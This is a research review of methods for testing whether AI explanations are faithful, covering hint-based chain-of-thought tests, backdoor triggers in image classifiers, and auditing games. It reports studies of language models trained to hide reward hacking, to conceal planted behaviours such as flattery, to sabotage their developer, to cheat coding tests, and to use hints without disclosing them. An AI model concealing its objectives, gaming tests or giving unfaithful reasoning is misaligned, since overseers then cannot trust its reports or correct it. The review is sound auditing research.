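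Researchers can also choose questions that make accidental switches to the hinted answer rare. In *CRoS* (2026), the hints point to wrong answers, and the score includes only questions that the model answers correctly without them. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses hints that point to the right answer and keeps cases in which a wrong answer becomes right and the reasoning never mentions the hint. This is riskier, because a model can correct its own mistake on a second attempt without using the hint, and its faithful reasoning would then be counted as unfaithful.

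### What silence and a mention can show

When the hint actually changed the answer, its absence from the model's reasoning is good evidence of an omission. The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the hint is part of the reason for the new answer. For example, reasoning that presents the answer as the result of a chemical calculation leaves out the hint's influence.

Mentioning a hint is weaker evidence of faithfulness than omitting it is of unfaithfulness, because a mention confirms only one part of the explanation. Suppose a model's reasoning includes a professor's preference for C, followed by three chemical arguments for C. The arguments may have contributed to the answer, or the model may have written them only because the hint had already settled it. The test cannot distinguish these cases because it changed only the hint. A model can also mention a hint and wrongly claim to have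 ignored it. A high score therefore shows that a model often discloses this kind of hint, but not that its reasoning is faithful in general.

Models may also disclose some influences more readily than others. *Examining the Faithfulness of DeepSeek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) used 445 logic puzzles. Young reports that the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so testing only one kind of hint would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

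### How a hint differs from a backdoor

A hint has the advantage of working on the model that people actually use, while a backdoor requires an altered one. But a hint is a less precise planted reference, because the experimenter knows that it made a difference but not how. A trigger like "cf" has no meaning and is connected to the target label only by training, whereas a hint has a meaning that the model can use in several ways. The model might copy the answer, look for arguments that support it, or recheck its own calculation and make a new mistake.

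Hints are also less reliable than triggers. A good trigger works almost every time, while Young's hints changed an average of 20.2% to 44.6% of answers, depending on the model. The results therefore apply only to the questions on which a model was easy to sway.

A model's failure to mention the cue also means something different in the two cases. The model can quote a hint because the hint's text is in the prompt. The trigger "cf" is also in the prompt, but nothing there indicates that it has a special role, so a model that fails to report a backdoor may have no usable information about it.

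Researchers can combine the two designs by training a model to follow hints. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic from problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so it could get about 75% of the answers right by copying. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints much more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. Chen, Benton and colleagues found something similar when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints. According to Young, the models' reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Rewarding correct answers can evidently teach a model to use a cue without disclosing it. In the arithmetic experiment, each of four changes to the training raised the share of reasoning that mentioned the hint.

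### Changing the reasoning instead of the question

Other tests change the model's reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. They also replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model did not need the reasoning to reach that answer.

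How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks and also varied with model size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* recounts that a model with 13 billion parameters scored as more faithful than both smaller and larger models from the same family.

These are removal tests for written reasoning, and they measure whether the reasoning affects the answer, not whether it is accurate. A large model may answer an easy question correctly with or without its reasoning, and the test will then count the reasoning as unfaithful even if it correctly describes the model's calculation. Conversely, if a hint biases a model and the model then follows its own bad argument to the wrong answer, the argument will pass even though it doesn't mention the hint.

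### Whether silence means incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A neural network's computation involves a huge number of operations, so any short account must omit most of them. They argue that reasoning that leaves out the hint may still be accurate about what it includes.

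In one study, three small language models answered questions with hints, and the hint test classified at least 80% of the relevant reasoning texts as unfaithful. The researchers then applied two other tests to the same texts. The first replaced the reasoning with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one of them. The second adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn single steps of its reasoning, and checked whether its direct answer changed. For one model, at least half of the testable texts had a step whose unlearning changed the direct answer.

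These results show that much of the reasoning that left out the hint was still connected to the answer, but the tests didn't measure whether the omission was harmless. Neither did a further analysis, in which Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions it. This is evidence against the idea that the reasoning is always an afterthought, but a reader who sees a bad argument for C still doesn't learn that the model wrote it because of a remark about a professor.

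Their other argument uses repeated attempts. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses with the hinted answer would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, and $c$ is the number of those that mention the hint. With the professor hint, the result was close to 0.9 at 16 attempts for one model, Gemma, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or in patterns of black squares.

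Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete, which they blame on tight length limits. However, drawing more samples doesn't make any of them longer. We would also expect the rise if each response had a modest chance of mentioning the hint. If that chance were 13%, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Someone who read only one response would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

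Reasoning that omits the hint is less misleading than reasoning that denies using it, so the distinction between incomplete and false is still worth keeping, although a yes-or-no score treats them alike. But omitting the hint is a serious fault in an account of what the model relied on, because the hint changed the answer.

### Whether unfaithful reasoning is still informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objects on more practical grounds in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect them in the reasoning. When a hint takes several steps to work out, the model needs to write out those steps to use it.

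METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, such as a sum hidden in a programmer's notes, and attached them to hard maths questions. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, and the models had failed each question in all ten attempts without a clue. A correct answer was therefore strong evidence that the model had used the clue. Some clues were too hard for the models to work out without writing down the steps. Among 21,272 responses with these clues, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

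This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, which accepts reasoning that shows every major step even if it misrepresents where the steps came from. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The relaxed definition accepts this reasoning because it shows both steps, although the model made up the dream. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

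METR also tested whether a language model could tell that a response had used a clue when it saw the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the prompt containing the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. It did almost as well on clues so simple that the reasoning often did not mention them.

The detection rate may be lower in other settings. By default, the models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt that made them use the clues reliably. METR acknowledges that this prompt could also have made the models mention the clues more. The questions were too hard for the models to solve, so a correct answer without a proper derivation may have revealed that a model used the clue. When a hint only decides between two plausible answers, the reasoning can contain a complete and sensible argument for either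 one, and a reader who hasn't seen the prompt has much less evidence that the model used the hint.

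## Whether investigators can find a planted behaviour they were not told about

Trigger-overlap scores test an explanation on an image that already contains the trigger. Someone checking an unfamiliar model has a harder task, because they don't know that yellow squares matter and may not have an image containing one. Some researchers therefore plant a behaviour, hide it from an investigator, and record whether the investigator finds it using a tool. The investigator can be a person or a language model.

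People can take part in this test without breaking the rule against human ratings, because they answer a question about the model, such as which object makes it output "bullfrog", and their answers can be checked against the planted behaviour. However, their success measures how useful the tool was for discovery, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. They may reach the right answer from an inaccurate explanation, or miss it because an accurate explanation is unreadable.

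### Sixteen attribution methods and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, first used an overlap test to see how well attribution methods locate a trigger when the user already has an image containing it. They planted backdoors in two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. The triggers were pictures 64 pixels wide, such as a smiley emoji, pasted into photographs. The researchers ran 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs containing a trigger and scored each attribution map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with the trigger's mask. As a baseline, they also scored a simple edge detector.

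Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The input gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and a Shapley-value method did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Casper and colleagues report no such advantage for the other ten methods, which include integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP.

Correlation gives low scores to methods that produce scattered dots, even when the dots fall on the trigger. The trigger covers about 8% of the picture. If a map marked a random tenth of the trigger's pixels and nothing else, every marked pixel would be correct, but the correlation would be only about 0.30. Occlusion has an advantage because it scores whole blocks, which suits a square mask. So the experiment shows that most maps match the trigger's area poorly, but some may still locate the trigger.

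### Generating the trigger from the network

Even a perfect attribution map can only mark what is in the picture, so it can't reveal a trigger unless the investigator has a picture containing it. Feature synthesis methods don't need such a picture. They generate an image or a patch and repeatedly adjust it to raise the network's score for a chosen label. If a smiley emoji makes a network output "bullfrog", a patch adjusted to raise the "bullfrog" score may come to look like a smiley.

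To test this, Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors of three types in a ResNet-50:

| Type | How the trigger appears | Triggers | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | pasted at a random position | smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style | the whole image takes on a texture | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | an object already in the photograph | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

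For the natural features, the researchers changed only labels, such as by relabelling some photographs that contained a fork as "cicada". Half of the patch and style backdoors worked only on one kind of picture. The green star, for example, made the network classify wallets as orangutans but did not affect how it classified other objects. The researchers also blurred the edges of the patches so that the network would not learn to respond to a sharp edge instead of the whole patch.

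They tested seven existing synthesis methods and two of their own. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, first synthesises patches that produce the target label, then searches 265,457 ordinary image patches for those that have a similar effect inside the network. People saw ten images from a method and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A thousand people took part, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine.

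No method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average. The four best methods were SNAFUE, two that make patches with an image generator, and one that visualises the network's output for the target label. Visualising neurons inside the network helped less. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the highest average, but not by a statistically significant margin. TABOR, which security researchers designed to recover triggers, was among the worst, and no method worked for the style backdoors.

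The multiple-choice format makes these results look better than they are. People who see only noise still have to choose an answer, and Casper and colleagues suspect that TABOR's noise sometimes happened to resemble the correct option. The researchers also ran every method on the target label, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar network would first have to work out which of its 1,000 labels to examine. Casper and colleagues add that backdoors are unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

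### Looking for an unknown shortcut

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image, and the engineer has no reason to suspect the tag.

The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a shortcut to images in one class of each collection: a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network used the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network defective if more than 85% of those images switched to the shortcut's class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three shortcuts.

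They then measured how similar pairs of maps looked, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are some of the results for the tag:

| Maps compared | Hands: input gradient | Hands: guided backprop | Dogs: input gradient | Dogs: guided backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network, tagged image, against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Normal network, tagged image, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
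| Defective against normal network, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The top row suggests that both methods can find the tag when it is in the image. But they also mark the tag when the network ignores it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's input gradient matched the tag slightly better than the gradient of the network that relied on the tag.

The bottom row applies to an engineer who has only untagged images. Guided backpropagation produced fairly similar maps for the two networks, so the engineer would get little warning from them. The input gradient's maps differed more, but an engineer who has only the defective network has nothing to compare them with. All the attribution methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

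*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares kinds of explanation on this task in a different way and claims, more optimistically, that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tested a separate question, whether people would notice what such a score detects, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model.

The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions and said how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A third set saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has specified. These are the median ratings:

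| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Defective model, not warned | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the defective model. TCAV can test only concepts that someone has already thought of, so these people confirmed a suspicion rather than discovering the defect. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without a warning. The median ratings from that group are slightly more favourable to SmoothGrad. They gave the defective model a 3 with SmoothGrad and a 4 with no explanation, and the normal model a 4 in both cases. But a lower rating doesn't show that anyone had found the shortcut.

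### Auditing games for language models

A language model can have a planted behaviour that is harder to describe than a tag or a square. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find such a behaviour through an auditing game, in which one team trains a model with a known fault and other teams try to discover it. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to reward. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

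Four teams are too few to compare tools, and each team can do the exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic replaced the people with agents, which are language models that choose and use tools by themselves. An agent that could chat with the same model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to get stuck on an early guess. When another program combined the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%.

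Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to finding the planted objective. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one planted objective, and Anthropic had used the same model to develop the agents. An outside auditor may also lack access to the training data.

### What the tools add to ordinary questions

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models so that they could compare tools on more than one fault. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method, KTO, also penalised examples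 of confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model checked whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools. With only an ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools exposed behaviour without looking inside the model. One, called prefilling, lets the investigator write the beginning of the model's answer. Another makes the model write the user's next message, and a third makes it continue plain text outside a chat. These tools made almost no difference on their own, but when another language model wrote many varied prompts for them, the success rate rose to 51.6% with prefilling, 53.2% with user-message generation and 58.0% with plain-text continuation.

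Five other tools used the model's internal activity. They included sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into features with readable labels, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe it in words. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessions, these five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had KTO training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

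Ten guesses make it more likely that an investigator will get one right. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the experiment cannot measure how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included a small test of this. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. This task was easier because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour.

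### Models trained to explain themselves falsely

An auditor may not need an interpretability tool if a model will reveal its behaviour when asked. If an experiment doesn't control what the model reveals about itself, an apparent gain from the tool may come from better questioning. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. To control for it, they trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or detecting policy violations.

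Each input has ten named fields, such as a car's price and colour. The correct decision comes from a random decision tree, a set of yes-or-no checks on one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false rule based on entirely different fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

The investigator, GPT-5.1, saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new inputs, and the score was the share of the model's decisions it predicted correctly. Every tool worked from the same ten inputs, so no investigator could score higher by asking more questions.

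Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a tool can add:

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of observed decisions, $V$ is the model's own explanation and $W$ is the tool's output. $\text{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy achievable with the information in brackets. $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision $Y$ on a new input $X$, beyond what the other information reveals. If $V$ already describes the model's rule accurately, $I$ is close to zero, so even a perfectly faithful tool adds almost nothing.

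These are the average accuracies:

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Input gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

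RelP, an attribution method that modifies the gradient calculation, helped with all three kinds of model, but when the model explained itself truthfully, reading its explanation helped more. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps the connections that lead to an output, gave no reliable benefit. RelP's lead was larger when the investigator saw fewer decisions. When the investigator saw three decisions instead of ten, RelP scored about 10 points higher than using no tool on models without a true explanation.

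Zhong and colleagues also wrote a baseline program that used no tool. It assumed that the rule was a decision tree and predicted by a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. It scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as RelP. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped about as much as the best tool tested for looking inside the model, but an auditor of an ordinary language model would not have that knowledge.

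The two benchmarks don't contradict each other. *AuditBench* did not test input gradients or RelP, and its behaviours have no list of ten fields to score. Zhong and colleagues object that its investigators could ask as many questions as they liked, so its results don't isolate the value of internal access. This objection matters for judging interpretability methods, but an auditor who only wants to find the fault has no reason to limit the number of questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that getting exceptional gains for investigating agents from interpretability tools remains an open challenge.

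### A useful hint and a faithful explanation

One of the clearest successes in *AuditBench* came from a tool that makes the model write messages as if it were the user. Investigators otherwise rarely noticed when a model praised only Anthropic researchers, and no interpretability tool helped. In the messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented messages were useful because they resembled the training data, but they don't explain how the model decides whom to praise.

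False hints can also waste an investigator's time. One tool in *AuditBench* adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest. The adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, and investigators who pursued these reports succeeded in 22.3% of runs, a lower rate than those who could only chat with the model.

Accurate information can also fail to help. One *AuditBench* model cheats on programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of such problems, which is close to the right answer. But the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. For another model, which is sceptical of AI regulation, features about government and regulation raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16.

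Casper and colleagues' synthesised patches raise the same problem for people. A patch that makes the network output "bullfrog" in many photographs is real evidence about the network, and anyone can check it by pasting the patch into more photographs. But the test counts the patch as a failure if nobody can see a smiley in it. Ordinary images can be just as ambiguous. SNAFUE once found patches that made the network confuse two dog breeds. Between them, the patches showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered.

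Zhong and colleagues know which fields each rule in *Pando* uses, so they could check the tools' scores against those fields without an investigator. Given a field the rule uses and one it doesn't, the input gradient and RelP would score the one it uses higher more than 79% of the time, while sparse autoencoder features would do no better than chance. The failure of the sparse autoencoders therefore cannot be due only to the investigator, GPT-5.1.

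The same comparison shows that an investigator can get much better at identifying the fields in a rule without becoming much more accurate on new inputs. For rules with four fields, Zhong and colleagues scored how well the fields named by the investigator matched the real ones. RelP raised this score from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy on new inputs rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because the investigator also needed the exact thresholds and the order of the checks.

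Sometimes the investigator doesn't use the tool. In *AuditBench*, investigators had a tool that made the model continue plain text, but in two thirds of runs they never used it. A version of the tool that generated its own prompts reliably exposed some behaviours in models trained on documents, but investigators with the plain version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

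## How the tests are themselves tested, and whether backdoor results carry over

The choice of metric can change which explanation method ranks best. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) scored four attributions of one film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", which a network had classified as positive. On sufficiency, which is measured by keeping only the top-ranked words, LIME came last and a method that deletes one word at a time came first. The two methods swapped places on a second metric, which counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the label flips.

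Either the two metrics measure different things, or at least one of them measures badly. Researchers have studied both possibilities.

### Three metrics with three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics "rank-non-equivalent" if they can put the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are all rank-non-equivalent to one another, using a single model with four features. The input has all four features, and removing a feature means setting it to zero. These are the scores that matter for the proof:

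| Features present | Model's score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. Infidelity here compares an attribution with those four drops. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness look only at the two features with the highest scores, and either keep or remove them. The proof compares three attributions:

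| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution is best on each metric. The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but features 1 and 2 contribute almost nothing without the other two, so keeping only that pair lowers the score from 20 to 1. If the model just added up its features, the first attribution would be best on all three metrics. The rankings differ because the features interact, which can happen even when, as here, adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

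The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often. *ICE* (2026) tested seven language models with two attribution methods and found that changing how the text was altered could move a faithfulness score on the same metric by as much as 44 percentage points. Deleting words typically inflated the scores on short texts, but the pattern reversed on long ones.

### The choices inside a metric

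Shanklin and colleagues describe a metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

Here $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons, $\omega$ is one comparison drawn from it, $\ell$ is the rule for assessing the model's score $s$ on the original input $x$ and the altered one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments, usually by averaging them. They rewrote eight published metrics in this form. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve use the same assessment rule, the fall in the model's score, but comprehensiveness deletes a single set of features, while the area over the perturbation curve uses a series of comparisons that delete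 more and more of them.

The scheme applies only to a fixed model and to comparisons chosen without querying the model further. This excludes backdoor tests, which alter the model, and tests that retrain it. It should also exclude Yin and colleagues' sensitivity test, which uses the model to search for the smallest change that flips the label.

Two metrics might disagree because people have different ideas of what faithfulness is, because they have made the same general idea precise in different ways, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second reason. In the four-feature example, the metrics disagree even though every number is exact and there is no measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, such as what to put in place of a deleted feature, could fall under either the second or the third reason. If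 they are right, collecting more data won't settle most of these disagreements. Someone has to argue for one set of choices based on what the explanation of the model is for.

### Choosing a metric for a credit refusal

Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed writing it by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in risk score among factors such as credit history by the Shapley rule, and listing the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, this procedure chooses the notice that scores highest on a particular faithfulness metric. The metric is computed by replacing groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and correlating the fall in risk with the share of the notice's factors that each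 group contains.

The choice of reference can change the reasons on the notice. Suppose each percentage point of available credit used adds 0.05 to the risk score and a missed payment adds 2. An applicant uses 60% of the available credit and has missed one payment. Compared with someone who barely qualified, using 55% with no missed payments, credit use accounts for 0.25 of the difference in score and the missed payment for 2. Compared with a very strong applicant who uses only 10%, credit use accounts for 2.5 and becomes the top reason.

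Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval threshold. The notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and help the applicant see where it fell short. One example in the official interpretation of the rules also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor.

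The same considerations don't settle how to treat factors that interact. One reason to use the Shapley rule is that it divides a joint effect between the factors instead of counting it twice. But as the short credit history example showed, dividing the effect can keep a factor off the notice even though correcting it would help the applicant most. The legal setting therefore supports an answer to only one of the two choices, but considering it is still more useful than asking which metric is best in general.

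### Comparing explanations with random ones

Chan and colleagues treat the disagreement as a question about how well each metric works. They define the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ really is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the metric scores $u$ as more faithful. Pairs whose correct order is known are hard to find, because the metrics were supposed to determine that order.

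Their solution is to compare a real attribution with random numbers. They took a text, explained the model's prediction with LIME, word deletion, the input gradient or integrated gradients, and made a rival explanation by giving each word a random score between 0 and 1. The random scores have nothing to do with the model, so the real attribution is very likely to be more faithful. They made 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text collections and two models, BERT and a convolutional network. These are the average results, with the number of times each metric has to run the model:

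| Metric | Diagnosticity on BERT | Diagnosticity on convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5.0 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation with output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Share of words deleted before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Whether deleting the top word flips the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1.0 |

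Monotonicity adds words back from least to most important and checks whether the probability rises with their importance scores. The correlation metric removes words and compares their scores with the resulting probabilities. Both need one model run per word, or about 193 for an average film review. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which do at least as well on average and need far fewer runs.

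The score in the bottom row is very low partly because the calculation counts ties as failures. This metric can only output 1 or 0, and deleting one word rarely flips a label, so most pairs tie at 0. A coin toss would score 50% and a metric that always tied would score 0%, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the metric rates random explanations higher.

Even the best metric fails to score the real attribution as better than random numbers about a quarter of the time. Some of these failures may be errors in the metric, but others may be correct, because the real attribution may be no better than random numbers. In the retraining experiments on photographs, several well-known attributions did no better than random rankings, and *ICE* found that attributions of language models' outputs did worse than random baselines in a third of the configurations it tested.

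Chan and colleagues prove that this uncertainty has a limited effect. If each pair has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being in the wrong order, the measured diagnosticity is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. If $\varepsilon$ were 10%, the true diagnosticity of comprehensiveness on BERT could be anywhere from about 67% to 87%, a range that covers or nearly covers the measured values of the next four metrics. Nobody knows what $\varepsilon$ is, but Chan and colleagues presume it is small because real attributions use information from the model.

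The test is also somewhat circular. Word deletion and comprehensiveness both measure how far the probability falls without certain words, so comprehensiveness is bound to give that method's explanations good scores. And the test does little to help developers choose between serious methods such as LIME and integrated gradients, because a metric might distinguish both from random numbers but not from each other.

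### Editing what a model believes

To test metrics for written explanations, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, make two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version treats Berlin as the capital of France and the other treats London as the capital, so both should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is. "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second. The faithful and unfaithful explanations are both fluent and relevant, unlike random words, so a metric can't separate them by quality. A metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher.

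In another task, the model counts how many items in the list "countertop, grape, kiwifruit" are fruits. The correct answer is 2. If an edit makes the model treat the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture, the answer is still 2, but because the model counts the countertop and the kiwifruit. The remaining tasks cover analogies between cities and countries, and questions that need several steps.

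They tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Most of the metrics alter a chain of thought, as Lanham and colleagues did, and record how the model's confidence changes. CC-SHAP compares the input words that SHAP credits for the answer with those it credits for the explanation. These are results for explanations placed before the answer:

| Metric | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Several steps: Qwen | Several steps: Gemma |
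|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Replacing it with filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. Replacing the reasoning with filler gave the best result in the table on one model and nearly the worst on the other for the same task. Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, scoring above 0.5 on both models in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant in only five of the eight cases, and its best score was 0.609. No metric was significantly better than guessing on the multi-step questions.

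These results are a strong reason not to trust a score from any one of these metrics, but they don't quite show that the metrics are noise. Most of the metrics test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, and they may measure that correctly. "Berlin is the capital" and "London is the capital" support the answer "No" equally well, so there is no obvious reason for a test of dependence to give a higher score to the explanation that matches the model's belief.

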